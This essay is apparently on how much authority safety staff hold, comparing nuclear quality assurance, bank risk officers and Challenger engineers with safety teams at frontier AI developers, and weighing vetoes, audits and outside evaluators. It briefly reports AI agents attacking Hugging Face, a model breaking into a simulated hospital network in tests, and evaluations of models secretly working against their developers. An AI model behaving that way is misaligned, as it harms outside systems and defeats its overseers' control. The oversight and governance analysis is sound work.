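American nuclear rules emphasize the independence of safety staff more than sign-off by a particular person. Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations covers quality assurance, the checking of work and equipment that affect a plant's safety. The people who do this checking must have enough authority and freedom to identify problems, propose solutions and confirm that the solutions are carried out. They must also report to managers senior enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". A separate federal law forbids employers to punish nuclear workers for raising safety concerns.

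The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio operated under these rules. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The hole went through roughly six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the high-pressure cooling water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started losing coolant and the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems.

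Workers at the plant had seen signs of the leak for years. There were rust-coloured deposits on the vessel, and filters had to be replaced repeatedly because they clogged with corrosion products. Like NASA's engineers with the O-rings, the workers grew used to these signs. The owner, FirstEnergy, later blamed a focus on production and a habit of doing the minimum that regulators required. It also acknowledged that its quality assurance staff had failed to stop the damage. These staff were independent of the production schedule, but that didn't help much because they held the plant to the same low standards as everyone else.

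The outside regulator didn't catch the problem in time either. In August 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked plants like Davis-Besse to check for cracks in the parts that pass through the lid, and it wanted the most vulnerable plants to do so by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked to wait for a planned refuelling shutdown in the spring. The regulator's staff had drafted an order to close the plant, but they agreed to let it run until mid-February. In December 2002 the regulator's inspector general found that it had allowed the delay largely to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy.

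No accident followed, and the regulator fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in 2005. The case shows that a company can comply with a rule on reporting lines while its safety staff miss a hole in the reactor lid. It doesn't show that the rules are useless, since one plant's failure is little evidence of how many problems quality staff have caught elsewhere.

### Risk officers at banks

Researchers have studied the authority of safety staff more systematically in banking than in the other industries. A bank's chief risk officer estimates how much the bank could lose on its loans and investments, and tries to keep those losses within limits. Banks give these officers very different amounts of power, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 strained all the banks at once.

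In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli compared more than 70 large American bank holding companies. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. The index took into account whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, how experienced the board's risk committee was and how often it met. They measured risk mainly by the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

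Banks with a higher index before the crisis had smaller falls on their worst days during the crisis, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year tended to be followed by a lower risk of extreme losses and a higher return on assets in the next. The risk officers' pay may matter more as a sign of standing than for the money itself. If a bank pays its risk officer almost as much as the head of trading, other executives can see that it expects them to listen to the risk officer.

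Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid studied a sample of 372 American banks in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012). Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board instead of the chief executive had significantly better share returns and return on equity during the crisis, though these returns were still mostly negative. Conventional signs of good governance, such as a more independent board, were mostly not associated with better returns.

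Neither result proves that a powerful risk officer makes a bank safer. Cautious banks may give their risk officers more power and also take fewer risks for other reasons. An invented group of 100 banks shows how this could mislead researchers. Fifty are cautious and have a 10% chance of failing, and fifty are bold and have a 30% chance. Risk officers have no effect on either figure, but 40 of the cautious banks appoint a powerful one, compared with 10 of the bold banks:

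| | Cautious banks | Bold banks | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful risk officer | 40 | 10 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 14% |
| Weak risk officer | 10 | 40 | 1 + 12 = 13 | 26% |

Banks with weak risk officers could fail almost twice as often as other banks even if the officers made no difference, because less cautious banks may hire weaker officers. Causation could also run backwards and hide a real benefit. A bank that plans to take more risk may hire a stronger officer to manage it, which would make strong officers look less effective than they are. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address these problems by using each bank's risk management index from the previous year and controlling for other differences between banks. That helps, but researchers can't measure everything that makes a bank cautious.

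Risk staff in a weak position can lose their jobs, as Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, did in 2004. In 2009, the year after HBOS needed a rescue, Moore told a parliamentary committee that the bank had dismissed him for warning that it was growing too fast. HBOS said that it had cut his job in a reorganisation and that an outside review had not supported his claims.

Regulators have since strengthened these jobs. The Federal Reserve requires the chief risk officer of a very large American bank to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. European Union law bars a large bank from removing its head of risk without the prior approval of the directors who supervise management. Under these rules, a chief executive can't quietly replace a risk officer over a disagreement.

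### What AI safety staff have in common with the others

The table compares the authority of these employees with that of safety staff at frontier developers:

| Who | Veto | Reporting line | Job protection | Outside regulator | Agreed standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers, 1986 | No; their managers could object for the company | Thiokol's managers | No special protection | None; NASA oversaw its own launches | Partial; managers could waive or reinterpret limits |
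| NASA's technical authorities | Over waivers of technical requirements | Senior engineering, safety and health officials | Ordinary civil service rules | None | Yes, written by NASA |
| Boeing's unit members | Yes, over what they certify | A separate unit inside Boeing, overseen by the FAA | Law forbids interference, but pay is still vulnerable | FAA | Yes |
| EU Qualified Person | Yes, over every batch | Varies by company | No special protection in the directive | National medicines authorities | Yes, for each medicine |
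| US nuclear quality staff | No general veto over running the plant | Managers senior enough to ensure independence | Law forbids retaliation | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Yes |
| Chief risk officers at large banks | Varies by bank | Chief executive and the board's risk committee in the US | In the EU, directors must approve removal | Banking supervisors | Partial; capital and liquidity rules |
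| Safety staff at frontier developers | Usually none | Executives | Some protection for reporting dangers | None in the US or EU that must approve each release | No |

AI safety staff most resemble Thiokol's engineers. They can warn, but executives usually make the release decision. They also have similar trouble presenting evidence for their concerns. Boisjoly could say only that the cold was "away from goodness" compared with the earlier flights, and OpenAI's expert testers said in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o felt slightly off. Both were right, but the decisions went against them because the opposing evidence was easier to present.

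Reporting lines can also be similar. Marshall's reliability staff worked under the director who oversaw hardware development, and OpenAI's safety teams now report to an executive who also runs research. In both structures, a manager with deadlines to meet can block a safety concern. The closest thing to a third key at an AI company is the committee of OpenAI's nonprofit that can halt a release, although its members are directors, not safety staff.

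AI safety staff are better off in some ways than their counterparts in other industries. A leading AI researcher can often move to a rival company, whereas Boisjoly had no rival shuttle program to move to. Some AI company leaders also say publicly that the technology could be catastrophic, which NASA's managers never said about the O-rings. Davis-Besse is a reason for some caution about relying on shared values, because people who all care about safety can still get used to the same warning signs.

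### Where the comparison breaks down

A batch of medicine normally does no harm until the company releases it, so a check just before release makes sense. An AI model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, so a veto over releases alone may come too late. An aircraft inspector also examines many copies of one design, while each new AI model may be able to do things the last one couldn't. In that respect AI is more like the space shuttle, which NASA treated as routine although the Columbia board considered it still experimental.

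The studies of banks are also an imperfect guide to AI companies. They measure how well risk officers protected the bank and its shareholders, whereas AI safety staff mostly worry about harm to people outside the company. A board may pay less attention to warnings about those people's losses than to warnings about the company's own.

The biggest difference is that AI has no agreed safety standard for staff to enforce. Engineers know how strong an aircraft's wing must be, and a pharmacist can look up how much of an impurity a tablet may contain. No comparable figure exists for how often a model may break into a simulated hospital. If the researcher's model succeeds in 3 runs out of 20, she and the chief executive may disagree about whether that is too many, and they have no rule to settle it.

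Each AI developer sets its own risk thresholds, which often depend on words such as "significantly" that require judgement. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to define which risks they will accept and explain why. This makes their reasoning easier to check but does not set a common limit. Other industries took decades to agree on their limits, often only after accidents. AI researchers have far less experience to draw on, and models may change faster than a committee can revise a standard.

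A Qualified Person who rejects a batch can point to the figure it failed to meet. Without such a standard, a safety researcher who blocked a model would be relying on her own judgement, and the company could fairly ask why hers should count for more than anyone else's. She might be wrong, and a two-month delay could also harm patients or customers. But if she had to wait for conclusive proof, she would be in the same position as Lund and Boisjoly.

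Even a written safety limit can be disputed. During the break in the Challenger teleconference, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told NASA's managers he understood that the boosters were supposed to be qualified for temperatures between 40°F and 90°F. He could see why they might question the engineers' figure of 53°F, but not how they could accept a launch below 40°F. Mulloy answered that the lower limit applied to the average temperature of the rocket fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because so much fuel would stay warm for hours in almost any weather, however cold the O-rings got. He had no authority to settle the dispute, and the managers told him they would pass on his concerns as advice.

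## Should safety staff have more formal power?

In the two-week case, the head of safety can only advise. Suppose the company had instead given her a veto, so that it could not release a model without her signature. She could have stopped the launch on the 14th without persuading anyone, and the chief executive would have had to change her mind, fix the model or find a lawful way around her. The case for such a veto has three premises:

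1. Safety staff know a model's dangers better than anyone else in the company.
2. Executives and investors would bear too little of the harm from a bad release, so they take too many risks.
3. Without formal power, safety staff lose the argument when the pressure to release is greatest.

Even if all three are true, a veto could still do more harm than good, so the objections need separate answers.

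### Do safety staff know the dangers best?

A researcher who has watched a model break into a simulated hospital's network knows more about that test than the chief executive does. But whether the company should release the model also depends on how well real hospitals defend their networks, whether a rival's model can already do the same thing, and what patients would lose from a delay. Safety staff have no special knowledge of these matters.

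Even safety specialists sometimes understand very little of what AI agents do. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said there were no good methods for overseeing many agents working together.

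The first premise is therefore true in relative terms, but the best-informed person in the company may still be badly informed. This is a stronger reason to let her delay a release while she investigates than to let her forbid it.

### How much of the harm would investors bear?

Investors have their own reasons to want safety. An accident can lower the value of their shares by leading to lawsuits, frightening customers and bringing in regulators. John Strand, who owns a security company, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that models going rogue are "an actual business risk". A pension fund that owns a little of every large company has another reason, because an AI accident that shut down ports or power grids would hurt the rest of its portfolio.

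These incentives work best for accidents that the company could pay for. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion. If its model does $50 billion of damage and a court makes it pay, its owners bear the whole loss. If the model does $5 trillion of damage, the company can't pay more than it is worth, so the victims bear at least $4 trillion. Suppose a safeguard costing $2 billion would lower the chance of the larger accident by one in a thousand. It would save society $5 billion on average but the owners only $1 billion, so owners who cared only about money would not buy it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this weakness of liability in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

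In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to keep liability but add regulation. He says companies should pay for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law, but he doesn't think liability alone can make AI safe. Mowshowitz, who quotes this passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points.

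Chief executives would suffer in a global catastrophe like everyone else, but they would gain far more than anyone else if the gamble succeeded. The second premise is weak for ordinary accidents and much stronger for the very large ones that worry safety staff most.

### Does persuasion fail under pressure?

The known decisions are evidence for both sides. OpenAI's testers failed to stop the GPT-4o update in 2025, but its safety team's findings led the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, when it had other new models to sell. No public case clearly shows safety staff using argument alone to stop a release that their company badly needed. Such cases may exist, since most objections never become public.

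Formal power can also fail, as OpenAI's board discovered when it dismissed Altman. Still, a veto changes what happens if nobody acts. A chief executive can ignore a head of safety who only advises and still release on time, but if the release requires her signature, it can't go ahead unless she signs or someone overrules her. She may still give in, but she has to put her name to the decision, and anyone who overrules her leaves a record.

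### Nobody elected the safety staff

A safety officer with a veto could keep a useful product from millions of people who never chose her. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks what right Dario Amodei has to set the speed of AI development and whether the industry should regulate itself. The same questions apply to his head of safety, whom the company hired and probably pays partly in shares. She may also come from a small professional community whose views about AI most people don't share.

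The chief executive is also unelected, and at most developers he already decides whether to release a model. With a safety veto, two unelected people would have to agree to a release instead of one. The veto would also be limited, because its holder could block a release but not order one.

But stopping a model can hurt people too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Such harm is a strong objection to a permanent veto. It is a weaker objection to a veto that expires after 60 days unless the board renews it, especially if the officer has to give the board her reasons in writing. The objection would be weaker still if she were enforcing a standard set by a legislature, as regulators do when they authorise medicines.

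### Refusing too much

People notice when a dangerous model causes an accident, but they seldom notice the benefits they miss when a safe model isn't released. If people blame a safety officer for accidents but not for blocking safe models, she has a reason to block almost every release.

Suppose 100 models come up for release. Ten would each cause an accident costing $10 billion, and the other 90 are safe. Blocking a safe model costs $1 billion, half of it the company's lost profit and half the benefit its customers would have had. The company pays a tenth of the damage from any accident. Tests can't separate the two groups perfectly, so a stricter rule stops more dangerous models but also more safe ones. The table counts only the mistakes:

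| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked | Total cost | Company's part of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 10 | 0 | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Lenient | 6 | 2 | $62 billion | $7 billion |
| Moderate | 2 | 12 | $32 billion | $8 billion |
| Strict | 1 | 35 | $45 billion | $18.5 billion |
| Block everything | 0 | 90 | $90 billion | $45 billion |

The moderate rule is best for society. An executive who counts only the company's costs would choose the lenient rule, while an officer who cares only about avoiding accidents would block everything. In this example, her mistake is worse than his.

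The answer changes if accidents cost more. At $20 billion each, the moderate rule is still best, but the lenient rule costs $122 billion, which makes it a bigger mistake than blocking everything. Above $55 billion, blocking everything is the best of the five rules. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage by taking over computers across the internet. If one model in ten would cause a $200 billion accident, the officer who blocked everything would be right. If only one in a hundred would, the moderate rule would again be best. People who disagree about a veto may therefore be disagreeing about how common and how bad accidents would be.

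This objection applies more to an outside regulator than to someone who works at the company. The head of safety will hear about every blocked model from the head of sales, and her shares lose value when revenue falls. Her colleagues may well push her towards the lenient rule. A board could also judge her on both kinds of mistake, for example by checking what happened when a rival released a model similar to one she had blocked. Better tests would help more than any change in the rules, because they would reduce both kinds of mistake.

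### Would a company that stopped alone lose ground?

Executives most often defend their right to decide by arguing that less careful rivals would otherwise take the lead, the same argument Anthropic used when it dropped its pledge to pause.

Whether stopping alone backfires depends on how the rival responds. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year and its rival has a 2% chance. If the two risks are independent, the combined chance is about 3%. If the careful company stops, only the rival's risk remains, so the public is worse off only if that risk rises from 2% to more than about 3%, perhaps because the rival has more money and fewer careful competitors to copy. That could happen after a long halt, but it's much less plausible after a two-month delay.

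Amodei's September essay tries to solve the problem by slowing everyone down together. He gives two reasons for acting now. AI systems have begun to help build their successors, which he thinks has made progress drastically faster since the summer, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly behaved swarm could attempt. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful AI, but that today's models would make an extra year or two very useful. He proposes three steps:

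- **Embedded evaluators:** each frontier developer gives outsiders the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
- **Coordination among democracies:** developers agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
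- **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

None of these steps gives a company's own safety staff a new right. The first gives rights to outsiders, and the other two depend on governments.

Many responses to Amodei's slowdown plan questioned who would benefit. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies and protect established ones. Leavy's UnHerd article is titled *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve American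 dominance. The plan can hardly both favor China and preserve American dominance, but the two governments will find it hard to agree while each suspects the other of benefiting.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* raises the more practical problem of verification. Satellites can count the missiles that arms control treaties limited, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators would partly solve this at companies that let them in.

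The same article describes a mathematical model of a two-player race, in which a leader who pauses may fall behind a rival who doesn't. In the model, the danger ends when the rival comes to think a catastrophe would be worse, not when it runs short of chips. The model is about countries. If companies behave similarly, a safety officer who blocked a release should publish as much of the evidence as she safely could, because a frightening test result might slow down a rival that would otherwise only gain from the delay.

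In *Coordinated pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI had already proposed that a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities should pause some of its work, and that other developers should then pause related work until they had adequate safeguards. Alaga and Schuett considered having one auditor test several companies' models, or legally requiring the pauses, partly because a private agreement between rivals might break competition law.

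Amodei also believes that one company can, on its own, get its rivals to take safety more seriously. In his November essay, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

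The competition argument is a strong objection to a long halt by one company, but a weak objection to a short delay. It doesn't apply to internal audits, protecting safety staff from dismissal or giving them direct access to the board, because these measures don't have to delay any model.

### What right would each proposal transfer?

A veto is only one of several proposals, and some of them give safety staff no new rights at all:

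| Proposal | New right | Who gets it | Whose power shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety officer's veto | To block or delay a release | The safety officer | Chief executive |
| Internal audit | To inspect any department and report directly to the board | Auditors employed by the company | Managers, who lose control over what the board hears |
| Pay tied to safety | To reduce executives' pay after poor safety results | Directors who set pay | Executives |
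| Staff-elected directors | To choose one or more directors | Employees | Whoever chose those directors before |
| Outside assessors | To see internal systems and publish findings | The assessors | Managers, as far as the contract says |
| Audits required by law | To inspect the company even if it objects | Auditors, and any agency that receives their reports | The company |

**A veto for a safety officer** would have little effect if the chief executive could dismiss the officer or rewrite the policy that created the veto. The board could require its own consent for a dismissal, as European law does for heads of risk at large banks. In Delaware, the company's charter would protect the veto better than a policy would, because the board and the shareholders normally both have to approve a charter change. The board could still overrule the officer, but it would have to give its reasons in writing.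 The head of safety in the two-week case would then have a right to delay the release, and the chief executive would have to ask the board to overrule the delay. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release, but none of the company's safety staff can.

**Internal audit** gives the board information but doesn't give auditors the right to decide. In the usual corporate arrangement, the people who build a product are the first line of defence against its risks, specialist risk staff are the second, and internal auditors are the third. The auditors check whether the first two are doing their jobs and report to the board instead of to management. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Jonas Schuett argues that they could find weak safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and receive complaints from whistleblowers. He also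 warns that they would slow work down, that management might capture them and that they would help only if they were skilled enough to recognise problems.

In the two-week case, internal auditors might confirm that staff had run every standard test and still miss the problem, because the hospital break-in came from a longer test. But the researcher could take her finding to the auditors, who could tell the board before the 15th.

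**Pay tied to safety** is meant to change what executives want. Microsoft began linking part of its senior leaders' pay to security goals in 2024. But directors can measure missed deadlines and security patches much more easily than the chance of a catastrophe. Bonuses are also small compared with founders' shares. For a founder with $20 billion of stock, a 0.025% fall in the share price cancels out a $5 million safety bonus. It would work better to hold back much of executives' stock for several years and cancel it after a serious accident, though founders who already own their shares would have to agree.

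**Staff-elected directors** would give employees votes, but safety staff are a small minority of them. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back in 2023, so a director they had elected would probably have voted to keep him. A seat that only safety staff could fill would avoid this, but it would be one of seven or eight, and the director would owe duties to the whole company. In Delaware, where stockholders elect directors, the company would probably have to give the staff who vote a special class of shares.

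### Outside assessors at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. The company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, and that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

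METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove narrow kinds of information, but METR can publicly disagree with a removal. Anthropic also encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The researcher in the two-week case could therefore walk over to METR's desks with her test result. METR could not stop the release, but the chief executive would know that an outsider might describe his decision in public.

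Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has also hired Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, to test models and their safeguards.

The American Conservative questions how independent these evaluators are. It says METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. It also says Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) instead says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work. An evaluator that has built a large business around one client has a reason to keep that client happy. Anthropic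 acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

The team's size is another weakness. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government, and the bank can't end the arrangement.

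### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, the day Amodei's first essay came out, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it examines | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they may talk to |
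| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; terms for a second assessment not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

These projects are useful. OpenAI is sharing unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, and METR can set its own priorities within its one training run. Apollo may publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

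But they don't amount to what Altman promised. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the main purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. The assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule would stop the researcher in the two-week case from discussing her concerns with Apollo without OpenAI's involvement, and she may want to talk to an outsider precisely because her managers haven't listened. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused.

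All three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn criticised the terms. Tomek Korbak, who had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly. Mikita Balesni said that in his last week there he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. The three were in dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point.

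OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It could still do so, since it calls these agreements a first phase. But Altman's pledge gave nobody any rights, and OpenAI set the assessors' rights in contracts two months later. This is good evidence for the third premise in the case for a veto, because OpenAI narrowed a promise that nobody could enforce when it had to work out what it would have to give up to keep it.

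### The White House accord and Illinois's SB 315

OpenAI says its assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed this page-long document on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of protection:

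- controls that monitor models during training and use;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders.

The accord comes close to Schuett's proposal, because it gives both internal and external auditors a way to reach directors. It also says companies will "empower an internal team", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But each company decides what "empower" means, and could comply without giving the team any right to delay a release. The accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It gives nobody outside the companies the right to enforce it, though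 the signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of frontier developers. Unlike the accord, it imposes a legal duty, which a company can't cancel when an audit becomes inconvenient. The requirement doesn't give safety staff a veto, but it helps them indirectly, because a chief executive who overrules them has to expect an auditor to read the file.

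An audit's value depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on what happens after a bad report. Mowshowitz doubts that audits will have much force unless someone settles these questions. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and he worries that a developer could give the authorities one document while following another. An auditor could catch this with the kind of access employees have, but not from the official documents alone.

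Congress could also override state rules like these. In his November essay, Amodei asks for a federal law requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He wants the law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. However, the draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately would restrict the states.
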